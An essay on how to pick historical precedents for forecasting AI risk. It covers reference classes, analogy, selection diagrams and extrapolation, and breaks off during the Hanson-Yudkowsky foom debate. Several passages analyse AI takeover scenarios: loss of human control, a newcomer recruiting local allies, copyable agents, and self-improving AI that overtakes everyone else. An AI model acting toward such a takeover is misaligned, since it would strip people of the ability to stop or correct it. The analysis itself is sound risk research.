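# Choosing Precedents for Advanced AI: Causal and Structural Similarity as Criteria for a Reference Class

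## What a reference class is and why the choice of one is disputed

Estimates of how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be often rest on precedent. Some writers start from earlier technologies, which people mostly learned to manage. Others start from conquests, in which a stronger society overran a weaker one, or from the rise of humans, which harmed many other species. These starting points lead to different estimates, so the debate has turned to what makes a past case a good guide to advanced AI.

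The *target* is the case whose outcome a forecaster wants to predict, which here is advanced AI. A *precedent* is a past case whose outcome serves as evidence about the target. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to the target to predict its outcome, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. A *similarity criterion* is a rule about which features a precedent must share with the target to be included in the class or given weight. The features proposed for AI include whether it pursues goals over many steps on its own, how far its abilities exceed those of the people it deals with, how easily people can copy it, how fast it acts, and how much it depends on human cooperation.

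### The textbook project

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the standard illustration of prediction from a reference class. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would take to hand in a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

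He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how this team compared with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which the ministry never used.

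Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking the *inside view* and the *outside view*. The inside view is a prediction from a model of how the particular case works, such as the number of chapters planned and the months each will take. The outside view is a prediction from the record of similar cases, which in the story gives a base rate of failure of 40 percent and a completion time of seven to ten years. Kahneman treats such figures as a starting point to adjust. For example, if one knows only that a woman lives in New York, the best guess at her height is the average for women in the city, and the guess goes up if one learns that her son plays center for his high school basketball team.

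The inside view failed because the plan did not allow for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but some such problem was bound to arise over a long project. The other teams had run into similar troubles, so their completion times already included the delays, and Fox did not need to know what had caused them.

The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman concedes. He calls the close match between forecast and result a fluke and bases his case on general grounds, on the condition that the forecaster has chosen the class properly. The numbers are also uncertain. Fox gave them from memory, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a forum post, quotes another published version, set in 1976, in which the record implied an even chance of failure. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) says he has told the story so many times that he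 can't be sure whether he remembers the event or the story. He adds that finding the right reference class is often difficult, though the class in this case, other people developing curricula, was easy to find.

The evidence is better for everyday tasks. LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the argument about forecasting AI, lists experiments by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, and finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also answered one day before the deadline, on average, so they could have made an accurate forecast from memory but did not.

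The economist Robin Hanson took that lesson to mean that people should also forecast the future of technology from classes of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the experiments concerned nearly identical cases. This year's Christmas shopping is very like last year's, but the invention of the internet is not much like the invention of agriculture. Someone else might group the internet with recent communications technologies and compare it with television. Yudkowsky calls the resulting dispute *reference class tennis*, in which each side asserts its own class and neither can show that the other's is worse.

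### One man, three death rates

Long before the argument about AI, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints a passage in which he imagines a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis and asks whether to predict the man's death from the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis.

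Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The ten-year death rate is 4 percent for people aged fifty, 9 percent for smokers and 2 percent for marathon runners. He belongs to all three classes, and the rates may all be accurate, but the highest is more than four times the lowest, and the rates alone give no reason to choose one over the others.

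The insurer could look only at people who are like him in all three respects, but it has records of just six. The observed death rate among six people can be 0 percent, 17 percent, 33 percent and so on, but never 2, 4 or 9 percent. If all six survived, the insurer has learned very little, because that result would occur 89 percent of the time if the true rate were 2 percent and 57 percent of the time if it were 9 percent. Estimating a rate near 4 percent with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 380 such people.

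The insurer also can't work out the answer from the rates for the larger classes. Smokers who run marathons may be unusually robust, or the running may strain hearts that smoking has damaged. In such cases, Reichenbach advised gathering more data on people in both classes. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, thinks one can often do better and offers a formula. If the rates in the two classes are r and s, the estimate for someone in both is rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)). His example is a man in an apartment building where 60 percent of the residents on his side and 40 percent of those on his floor own a car. The formula gives a 50 percent chance that he owns one, which seems fair.

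Applied only to the rates for smokers and marathon runners, the same formula gives a 0.2 percent risk of death, so learning that a marathon runner smokes would cut his estimated risk to a tenth of what it was. The formula's neutral point is 50 percent, so the smokers' 9 percent death rate counts as further evidence that he will live. An insurer would rather compare the 9 percent with the general death rate, because what matters is how far smokers' risk differs from normal. But someone must then choose the class that sets the general rate, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class.

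### Narrowness, reliability and homogeneity

In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) sorts the classical answers into three criteria. Two come from Reichenbach, who told forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. The third comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

A reference class gets narrower with every feature its members must share. Narrowing seems sensible, because a forecaster who knows that the man smokes should not ignore that. But a class defined by all of his features contains only the man himself, and his outcome is what the insurer wants to know. An American court came close to this in *United States v. Shonubi*, a case that Buchholz discusses at length. Charles Shonubi arrived at New York's Kennedy airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence at his trial pointed to at least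 seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total for all eight, but no one had weighed the other seven loads. The first estimate multiplied the known load by eight, so its reference class was a single trip. The judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips.

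Critics of the second estimate asked why it used those 117 smugglers rather than all smugglers at Kennedy airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also collected tolls at the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have put his total near zero. Preferring the narrower class doesn't settle the choice between the first two alternatives, because neither contains the other, and the same is true of smokers and marathon runners.

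A reference class is reliable when it has enough cases for the rate to be stable. The class of all fifty-year-olds has easily enough, but it mixes very different people. If a fifth of them smoke and die at a rate of 9 percent, while the rest die at 2.75 percent (the numbers are again invented), the average is exactly 4 percent, which is not the rate for either group. Buchholz proposes that information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions, a reasonable definition wherever outcomes keep coming in and someone can check the predictions against them.

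Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, addresses the mixing with a criterion of homogeneity. A class A is homogeneous with respect to an outcome B if no further feature C changes the probability of B within the class, that is, if there is no C for which P(B given A and C) differs from P(B given A). Among the fifty-year-olds, smoking changes the probability and eye color presumably doesn't. The forecaster should split the class by every relevant feature and by no irrelevant one, since an irrelevant split discards cases without making the class more homogeneous.

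Salmon's "no further feature" condition requires that no relevant split exist even in principle, so a class can fail it even if nobody has found such a split. He imagines a magic penny that is tossed just before each spin of a certain roulette wheel, with heads meaning red and tails meaning black. If such a penny existed, the spins of that wheel would not form a homogeneous class, however random they looked. The serious candidate he discusses for a homogeneous class is radioactive decay, which many physicists regard as undetermined. Illness, war and technology offer nothing comparable. In practice, forecasters use a weaker standard, which Salmon also recognized, and split classes by the features they already know to be relevant. A class that meets this standard may therefore stop meeting it as forecasters learn more.

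He also had to rule out using the outcome itself as a dividing feature. Any mixed class splits perfectly into the members that had the outcome and the members that did not, so allowing that split would leave almost no class homogeneous. Anyone who picks features for historical precedents after learning how each of them ended faces a milder form of the same temptation.

The three criteria also conflict. Every added feature shrinks the class, and a statistical model with many features and few cases will overfit, meaning that it fits the chance details of those cases and predicts new ones badly. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid this trade-off, because some of them fit their data closely and still predict well. But this depends on very large data sets, and no list of precedents for AI is nearly that large.

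Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects people who do not define probability as a frequency. Variants of it arise for versions of the classical interpretation (probability as a share of equally possible cases), the logical one (the degree to which evidence supports a claim), the propensity one (a physical tendency) and the subjectivist one (a person's degree of belief). The subjectivist variant matters most for AI, where a stated probability is nearly always somebody's degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point against a proposal in medicine to treat a patient's probability as the doctor's personal confidence. The doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape that confidence, and so does anyone who estimates the risk from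 AI.

### Surface, structural and causal similarity

On the statistical criteria, a feature is relevant if the rate differs between cases with and without it, whatever the reason. Yellow-stained fingers would divide the class of fifty-year-olds much as smoking does, because smokers tend to have them, even though cleaning the fingers would not prevent any deaths. An insurer with plenty of records may not care whether a feature is a cause, because stains and smoking went together in its last thousand customers and probably will in the next thousand. But it matters when the new case is unlike the old ones, such as a cook whose fingers are yellow from turmeric.

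Statistical relevance therefore needs to be supplemented with an account of how two cases are similar. *Surface similarity* consists of shared features that play no part in producing the outcome. Two cars may be the same shade of red, but that does not help predict whether the second will start on a cold morning. *Causal similarity* means that the same mechanism produces the outcome in both cases. A red car and a white van with equally old batteries are causally similar, because cold slows the chemical reaction in both batteries and weakens the current that turns the engine. The van is the better precedent for the car, although the two red cars look more alike.

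*Structural similarity* is a match in how the parts of two cases relate to one another, whatever the parts are. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and sweating and shivering keep a human body near 37 degrees. In both, a drift away from the set point triggers an action that reverses the drift. They share this structure but not a mechanism, since the thermostat works through a switch and a boiler and the body works through nerves, glands and muscles. The match supports some predictions, such as that either system will overshoot if the correction arrives late. But the share of boilers that break down in a given winter doesn't help predict how often people get heatstroke, because breakdowns depend on what the parts are made of. A structural match can suggest what might happen, but it doesn't give the forecaster a base rate.

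Causal similarity looks like the strongest of the three. *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017), a forum post, argues for it using Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being informative once people have a reason to push it up. For example, when officials reward schools for test scores, the scores rise without any better teaching. A forecaster who knew only the record would expect every rewarded measure to become unreliable, but one who understands the mechanism can pick out exceptions. A central bank can use gross domestic product to guide its decisions, because the manager of a shoe factory contributes so little to the national figure that he gains nothing by faking his sales. The post concludes that once people have an explanation that good, they no longer have reason to argue over reference classes. That seems right for schools and shoe factories, where there is plenty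 of data to test the explanation, but where rival explanations are untested, people argue over the explanations instead.

### Why advanced AI is a hard instance

The outcome at issue is large-scale harm from loss of human control over AI, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct the systems. Deliberate misuse by people who remain in charge is a different outcome. This definition affects which precedents count as instances of the outcome. The atomic bombs of 1945 killed people on an enormous scale, but they were dropped on human orders, so they count as harm from new technology but not as loss of control.

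An insurer can test two ways of grouping customers by finding the customers for whom they predict different death rates and counting how many die. That takes many cases, and there are few candidate precedents for AI. It is also unclear that they belong in the same class. *The Outside View isn't magic* raises this objection to two well-known attempts to fit the great transitions of history to a single trend, one by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the other by Hanson. Hanson's series runs from the growth of the human brain through farming and industry to computer copies of human minds. Both attempts rest on a handful of points, which Kurzweil and Hanson may have selected to fit, and each transition has its own local explanation. A commenter under the post disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread may underlie several of the transitions. If so, those transitions share a cause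 and make a better class than the post allows.

When there are few precedents, it is also easy to find a similarity criterion that fits by luck. Suppose six precedents have known outcomes, some good and some bad, and each has thirty yes-or-no features set by coin flips. The chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the good outcomes from the bad is about 61 percent. The example is invented, but anyone who already knows how the conquests and the technologies turned out, and then looks for such a feature, is in a similar position.

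Kahneman could compare both forecasts with the date the book was finished, but there is no such result for AI yet, because large-scale loss of control has not happened. Its absence so far is weak evidence about systems more capable than today's. If it did happen, the lesson about which reference class to use would come too late to help.

Some of the AI systems being compared do not exist yet. The insurer knows that the man smokes, but someone applying a similarity criterion to AI has to predict whether future systems will pursue goals of their own accord, how far they will surpass people and how much they will still depend on them. Some of the answers depend on choices that developers have yet to make. Including a precedent because AI will resemble it therefore requires one prediction about what the systems will be like and another about what happens when something is like that. Two forecasters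 who agree completely on the second can still give very different odds because they disagree on the first.

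## When a causal finding carries over from one case to another

Philosophers of science and statisticians asked what makes one case a good guide to another long before anyone looked for precedents for AI. Most of their examples are drugs tested on rats, social programs that a government tested in one place, and arguments from the history of physics. In each example, someone knows what happened in one case and wants to predict what will happen in another that is hard or impossible to test directly.

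### Conditions for a sound analogy

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it, and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain a distinction that the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in 1966. *Horizontal* relations are likenesses between two cases, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both have moons. *Vertical* relations hold within a single case, such as any connection on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. Reid lists only horizontal relations, so his argument doesn't connect having a moon or turning on an axis to the presence of life.

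John Stuart Mill held that each resemblance makes the conclusion more probable, unless we know the resemblance to be irrelevant. An argument from resemblance therefore depends mostly on which resemblances we know to be irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

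Hesse therefore set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the cases must be alike in observable ways, not just in mathematical form. Second, the shared features must be causally connected to the predicted one in the precedent, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack a property or causal relation that is essential in the precedent. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. The comparison failed the third condition when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved as it flows, because conservation is central to how fluids behave.

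All three conditions are too strict. Many good arguments in physics start from shared equations, and in mathematics there is nothing observable to compare. The causal condition would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal rods attract lightning. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its color, crooked path and sulfurous smell. He knew that points attracted the fluid but knew of no causal link between that attraction and the twelve properties. His list was still a good guide, because lightning is electricity and the shared properties were signs of it. He also proposed an experiment to test the prediction.

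Whether a difference between two cases is essential depends on the prediction. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles are flat and boxes are not, which is a basic difference for many purposes, but it doesn't undermine this conjecture.

Structural similarity is no better as a general test. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that an analogy is stronger the more it matches whole systems of connected relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing now and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars then. But cold hinders life, so the closer match makes life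 less likely. A criterion that gave weight to every shared feature would count the cold in favor of life on Mars.

The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) starts from the vertical relation, which is the connection in the precedent between the shared features and the predicted one. An advocate of the analogy must first state this connection, a requirement Bartha calls *prior association*. There must then be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which he calls *potential for generalization*. For the rectangles, the connection is a proof that the square has the largest area. The advocate lists every assumption the proof uses and checks whether any is known to fail in three dimensions. A difference between the two cases, however large it looks, matters only if it removes something the proof needs.

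Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would cause harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the precedent to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the precedent did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the opportunity to inspect mattered more than that resemblance because it was part of the reason for the original ruling.

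Bartha's test is useful for historical comparison because it requires someone who cites a conquest as a precedent to explain why the conquerors won. That explanation determines which differences from the target case are relevant. But two historians who explain the same victory differently will disagree about which differences those are.

### Norton's local facts

John Norton doubts that general conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. His book *The Material Theory of Induction* begins with the simplest scheme, in which one thing has a property, another resembles it in some respect, and so the second probably has the property too. Logicians long ago added that the resemblance must be causally connected to the property. But living underwater is causally connected with having gills in fish, and whales live underwater without gills. Each further condition raises new questions, such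 as what counts as a causal connection, which someone eventually has to settle by judgment.

In his view, an inference from one case to another is only as good as a particular fact that covers both, which he calls *the fact of analogy*. In 1610 Galileo reported that, as sunlight advanced across the moon, bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of it, grew, and merged with the lit part. He concluded that they were mountaintops catching the light first, as happens at dawn on Earth, and calculated that some were about four miles high. The fact of analogy here is that the dark patches are shadows cast by sunlight traveling in straight lines. Once that is established, the argument no longer needs the comparison with Earth. Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a person's head turning toward a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest.

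Norton also cites an analogy that engineers expressed as an equation and tested. A gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction and loses heat to them if they are cooler. The Reynolds analogy holds that the two losses happen in the same way, which implies f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is easier to measure than heat transfer. It is roughly correct for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid that flows smoothly. Engineers found these limits by measurement, without judging how similar momentum and heat are.

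This is good advice where the common fact is plain or testable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that often it is neither, and that Norton's view then leaves people with almost no criteria for judging an analogy. The objection is fair, and it usually applies to analogies for AI. A person who argues from conquest relies on some general claim, perhaps that a much more capable group tends to take control from a less capable one. Norton's view implies that people should test this general claim and treat the conquest as only one piece of evidence for it.

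### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give an exact answer for the case in which people already agree on how the causes fit together. They imagine that researchers in Los Angeles run a randomized trial of a treatment and measure its effect separately for each age group. The researchers then want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and there has been no trial. A natural step is to keep the effect for each age group and average the effects using New York's mix of ages:

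P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is an age group. The expression do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment, as in a trial, instead of recording who chose to take it. The star marks a quantity for New York. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome for treated people in age group z in Los Angeles, P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that group, and Σz adds up the products over all the age groups. The effects come from the trial, so the only data needed from New York is a count of its residents by age.

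The step assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a *selection diagram*. They start with an ordinary causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, here from treatment and age to outcome. They then add *selection nodes*, written S. An arrow from S to a variable means that whatever determines that variable may differ between the two populations. Here S has an arrow to age, because the cities differ in their mix of ages. It has no arrow to the outcome, which represents the assumption that age-specific effects are the same in both cities.

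The formula holds if z is a feature that people have before the treatment and if z is *S-admissible*. This means that, among people who receive a given treatment and share the same z, the probability of the outcome is the same in both populations. To check this on the diagram, one deletes any arrows into the treatment and sees whether z blocks every path from S to the outcome. Age blocks the path S → age → outcome, because the difference between the cities affects the outcome only through age. S-admissibility is Salmon's homogeneity applied to a single feature, the population a case comes from.

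Suppose now that the cases are societies in which a newcomer tries to take control. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the past, newcomers prevailed in 80 percent of cases where some local groups were ready to side with them, and in 20 percent of cases where none were. Such allies were present in 90 percent of past cases, so newcomers prevailed in

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

of all past cases. A forecaster who took the base rate from this class would predict 74 percent for the target. But suppose that allies are present in only 30 percent of target cases. If the presence of allies is the only difference that matters, the formula gives

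0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

The forecaster could still use the 90 percent of precedents that had allies, even though they differed from the target in an important respect, and did not need a precedent that matched the target in every way. Forecasters can correct for a relevant difference as long as they know which part of the causal process it affects and can measure it.

The correction fails if the 80 and 20 percent rates differ in the target. Perhaps allies mattered in the past because they supplied food, guides and most of the soldiers, and the newcomer in the target case needs none of these. It might then prevail 75 percent of the time without allies. With allies present in 30 percent of cases, the overall figure would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 75% = 76.5 percent, about double the corrected estimate and slightly above the original base rate. In the diagram, S now has an arrow directly into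 the outcome, and knowing about allies does not block it. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the rates they apply to no longer hold. If the forecaster trusts the 80 percent but knows nothing about the rate without allies, the overall figure could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent.

### Where the correction can go wrong

The example counts only the allies a newcomer finds on arrival. Newcomers also recruit allies, and then the presence of allies is partly a result of the attempt to take control. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the same problem in medicine, where a drug may affect the risk of heart disease by changing a patient's cholesterol level. The weights must then be the shares that would occur under the treatment, P*(z | do(x)), rather than the shares before it. Suppose allies are waiting in 30 percent of target cases, but a persuasive newcomer would end up with allies in 70 percent.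 The estimate rises from 38 to 62 percent (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), even though allies are no more useful than before.

Another difficulty arises when the records contain only a stand-in for the cause. In one example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. Suppose New Yorkers score differently on proficiency from people in Los Angeles. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the effect of the treatment may differ too. But if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the effect is the same in both, and reweighting by language would introduce an error.

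In the invented example, suppose historians know only whether a newcomer signed a treaty with a local group. In the past, newcomers with allies always signed one and the others never did, so treaties exist in 90 percent of past cases. They exist in only 30 percent of the target cases. If treaties are rarer because allies are rarer, the correct estimate is 38 percent. If allies are as common as ever but sign treaties less often, it is 74 percent. Both situations produce the same records of treaties and outcomes in past cases and the same count of treaties in the target cases. More records of the same kind would not distinguish them, because nobody recorded why treaties became rarer.

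The past rates may also be misleading even for the cases they come from. The Los Angeles figures come from a randomized trial, but nobody can randomize conquests. Newcomers without allies may have attacked mainly when the local rulers were already weak. If so, the 20 percent describes attacks on weak rulers, and a newcomer without allies would do worse against a strong one. Randomization also lets researchers ignore some differences between populations. If New Yorkers are keener to take a treatment, that doesn't affect how well it works, so researchers can drop a selection node that points only into the treatment. With historical cases, this is safe only if the newcomers who chose to attack were not the ones with unusually good chances.

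If a diagram has a selection node pointing into every variable, we have no reason to believe that the two populations share any mechanism, and nothing carries over. Many diagrams fall between this case and the case with a single difference, and people cannot always tell by looking which ones allow a transfer. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure that determines from the diagram whether the populations have enough in common, so people who agree on the diagram no longer need to use judgment to settle that question.

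Pearl and Bareinboim also suggest that agreement is rare because researchers like to list threats to a comparison, which makes them look careful, but avoid stating the assumptions under which it would hold, which would invite criticism. People arguing about precedents for AI may be tempted to do the same. Saying that AI is unlike any earlier technology or conquering army is easier and less risky than naming the mechanism that stays the same, but a precedent can't support a prediction until someone names that mechanism.

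### The extrapolator's circle

*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, sets out two challenges for any account of extrapolation. The account must explain how an inference can be justified when the two cases differ in causally relevant ways, and how someone who knows little about the target can tell that the precedent is suitable. Selection diagrams meet the first challenge but not the second, because drawing one requires knowing where the selection nodes belong.

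The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, illustrates it with tests for substances that cause cancer. Researchers give a substance to rats because they can't ethically give it to people. The result applies to people only if the substance acts the same way in both species. But to establish that, researchers would seem to need to know how it acts in people, and then they wouldn't need the rats. In the invented example, the obvious way to check whether newcomers without allies still prevail 20 percent of the time is to watch many such newcomers in the target cases, which would make the past cases unnecessary.

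*Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) examines sophisticated strategies that econometricians have proposed for using a policy's measured effects in one population to predict its effects in another. It argues that these strategies are circular because they require so much information about the second population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

One way around the circle is to assume that the cases are alike unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation becomes easier to justify the less people know, because they are aware of fewer differences. The assumption is also unreliable for closely related animals. In *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) compared the results of cancer tests in rats, mice and hamsters under similar conditions. A chemical that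 caused cancer in one species also did so in a second about 75 percent of the time. That is useful information, but the prediction still failed for about one chemical in four.

### Comparative process tracing

Steel replies that researchers don't need to know the target's whole mechanism. They can divide the process into stages and compare only the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. He calls this *comparative process tracing*.

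His main example concerns aflatoxins, which are toxins that molds produce. They cause cancer in rats but did not in tests on mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but that alone doesn't prove the toxins are the cause, and a trial on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore had to decide whether people were more like rats or more like mice.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, although faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the substance very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In the livers of living rats, the remaining toxin attached to DNA at guanine, one of DNA's building blocks. These cells had an unusually high number of mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair, and researchers found the same effect in laboratory cultures of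 cells from several sources, including humans. The mutations also appeared in active cancer-causing genes in exposed rats, but not in unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for humans than the mouse.

The second phase was informative because rats and mice, the two candidate precedents, differ there and researchers could observe it in humans. They did not have to give a person the toxin and wait for cancer. Counting shared features would have helped little, since rats and mice have nearly everything in common and the feature that separated them was a detail of liver chemistry.

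The method can leave out still more stages if the process has a bottleneck, meaning a stage through which all earlier influences must pass. Suppose a cause produces an outcome through stages A, B, C and D, in that order. If differences at A, B or C can affect the outcome only by changing D, it is enough to compare D and whatever comes after it, even if the earlier stages are unknown.

This escapes the circle only if researchers can observe some of the target's stages and those stages would reveal the differences that matter. For aflatoxin, human cells grown in a dish met both requirements. A forecaster who can observe only the target's earliest stages is in a worse position, because a difference may arise later. The forecaster also has to know which stages are likely to differ, and that knowledge comes from earlier work on similar processes. Toxicologists knew to look at metabolism because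 it often determines whether a compound causes cancer.

### Hidden pathways and misleading models

Tracing one pathway does not reveal whether the target has others. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates certain immune cells by binding to a receptor on them. Researchers first tested it on monkeys because the part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in monkeys and humans. They then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused the monkeys no harm, and it set off a runaway immune reaction. A likely explanation is that the kind of cell that drove the reaction in humans lacks the receptor in monkeys. The monkeys were a good precedent for the pathway researchers had in mind, but the harm came through another one.

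A precedent can also be falsely reassuring or discouraging because of something peculiar to it. When Akira Endo and his colleagues tested compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering statins, on rats, it had almost no effect on their blood cholesterol. His company nearly gave up on it. Endo found that the rat's liver responded by making more of the enzyme the drug blocked, which canceled the effect. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys. So the rat was a good model for aflatoxin but a bad one for compactin, and no ranking of animals by their general closeness to humans would have given the right answer both times. Whether a precedent is suitable depends on the outcome in question and how it comes about.

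When biologists can't compare mechanisms directly, they have two other ways to judge whether a finding carries over. First, they can rely on common descent, since two species that inherited a process from the same ancestor are likely to have kept much of it. Conquests, inventions and AI systems have no common ancestor in this sense, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Second, biologists can look for the same result in many species that differ from one another. From 1913 onward, researchers found that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and later experiments found the same in other species, although not in rats or dogs. Nobody yet understood the mechanism, but each species differs from humans in its own way, and it would be a coincidence if many unrelated differences produced the same result.

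This second approach could apply to historical cases. If people lost control to newcomers in settings that had little else in common, the outcome probably does not depend on the peculiarities of any one setting. But those peculiarities must be independent across cases, and ten conquests by the same empire would share many of them. Agreement among precedents also cannot rule out a causal pathway that exists only in the target case, as the TGN1412 trial showed for drugs.

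Process tracing may be of limited use outside biology. *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that it is unlikely to help with typical questions in econometrics and public policy. Trott notes that social mechanisms are harder to pin down than chemical ones and that social systems may be less stable. Steel gives the example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow a second rice crop each year. At first nearly everyone was better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, so they began to rent machines instead of hiring laborers. Wages fell, and landowners cut back on the feasts and bonuses that had kept their workers loyal. The project changed how the village worked, so an account that was accurate beforehand would have become wrong.

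### Where the diagram comes from

People who agree on a diagram can use the theory to list the differences that matter. In the invented example, they need to know how often the target has local groups ready to side with the newcomer, whether the newcomer can recruit more, and whether it prevails as rarely without allies as earlier newcomers did. They can ignore differences that have no path to the outcome, even striking ones. Someone could at least try to answer each of these questions about the target, which makes them better than asking whether AI is more like a conquering army or a steam engine.

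Pearl and Bareinboim say that drawing the diagram requires background knowledge of where the two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than knowing how causes work in one of them. Statistics about the precedents can't supply the diagram. In the treaty example, the same records fit two diagrams that give 38 and 74 percent. A selection node also describes a difference between the precedents and the target, and the precedents contain no information about the target, however many there are. A historian with perfect records of every conquest could draw the causal diagram for conquests and still not know where to put the selection nodes.

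The precedents are least informative about features that none of them had. Suppose every past newcomer was a group of people who needed food and sleep and took twenty years to raise a replacement. Since these features never varied, a forecaster cannot tell from the record how much they contributed to the outcome. If the target is a newcomer that people can copy in minutes, the formula requires the rate at which such newcomers prevailed in the past, but there were none. A forecaster can estimate that rate only with a theory of what copying does. Two forecasters with different theories can use the same precedents, make no arithmetic mistakes and still arrive at 38 and 76.5 percent. They would have to study the newcomer to find out which estimate is closer.

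## The argument over which similarities count for AI

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks in blog posts about how suddenly AI might overtake people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that long-term trends are only suggestive. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. People could also lose control of AI in other ways, so a precedent that makes this kind of takeover look unlikely may be weak evidence about the others.

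Hanson opened with a test case, an imagined company called UberTool that keeps using its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without displacing much. Hanson explained this by arguing that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why an AI built by a small team should do any better.

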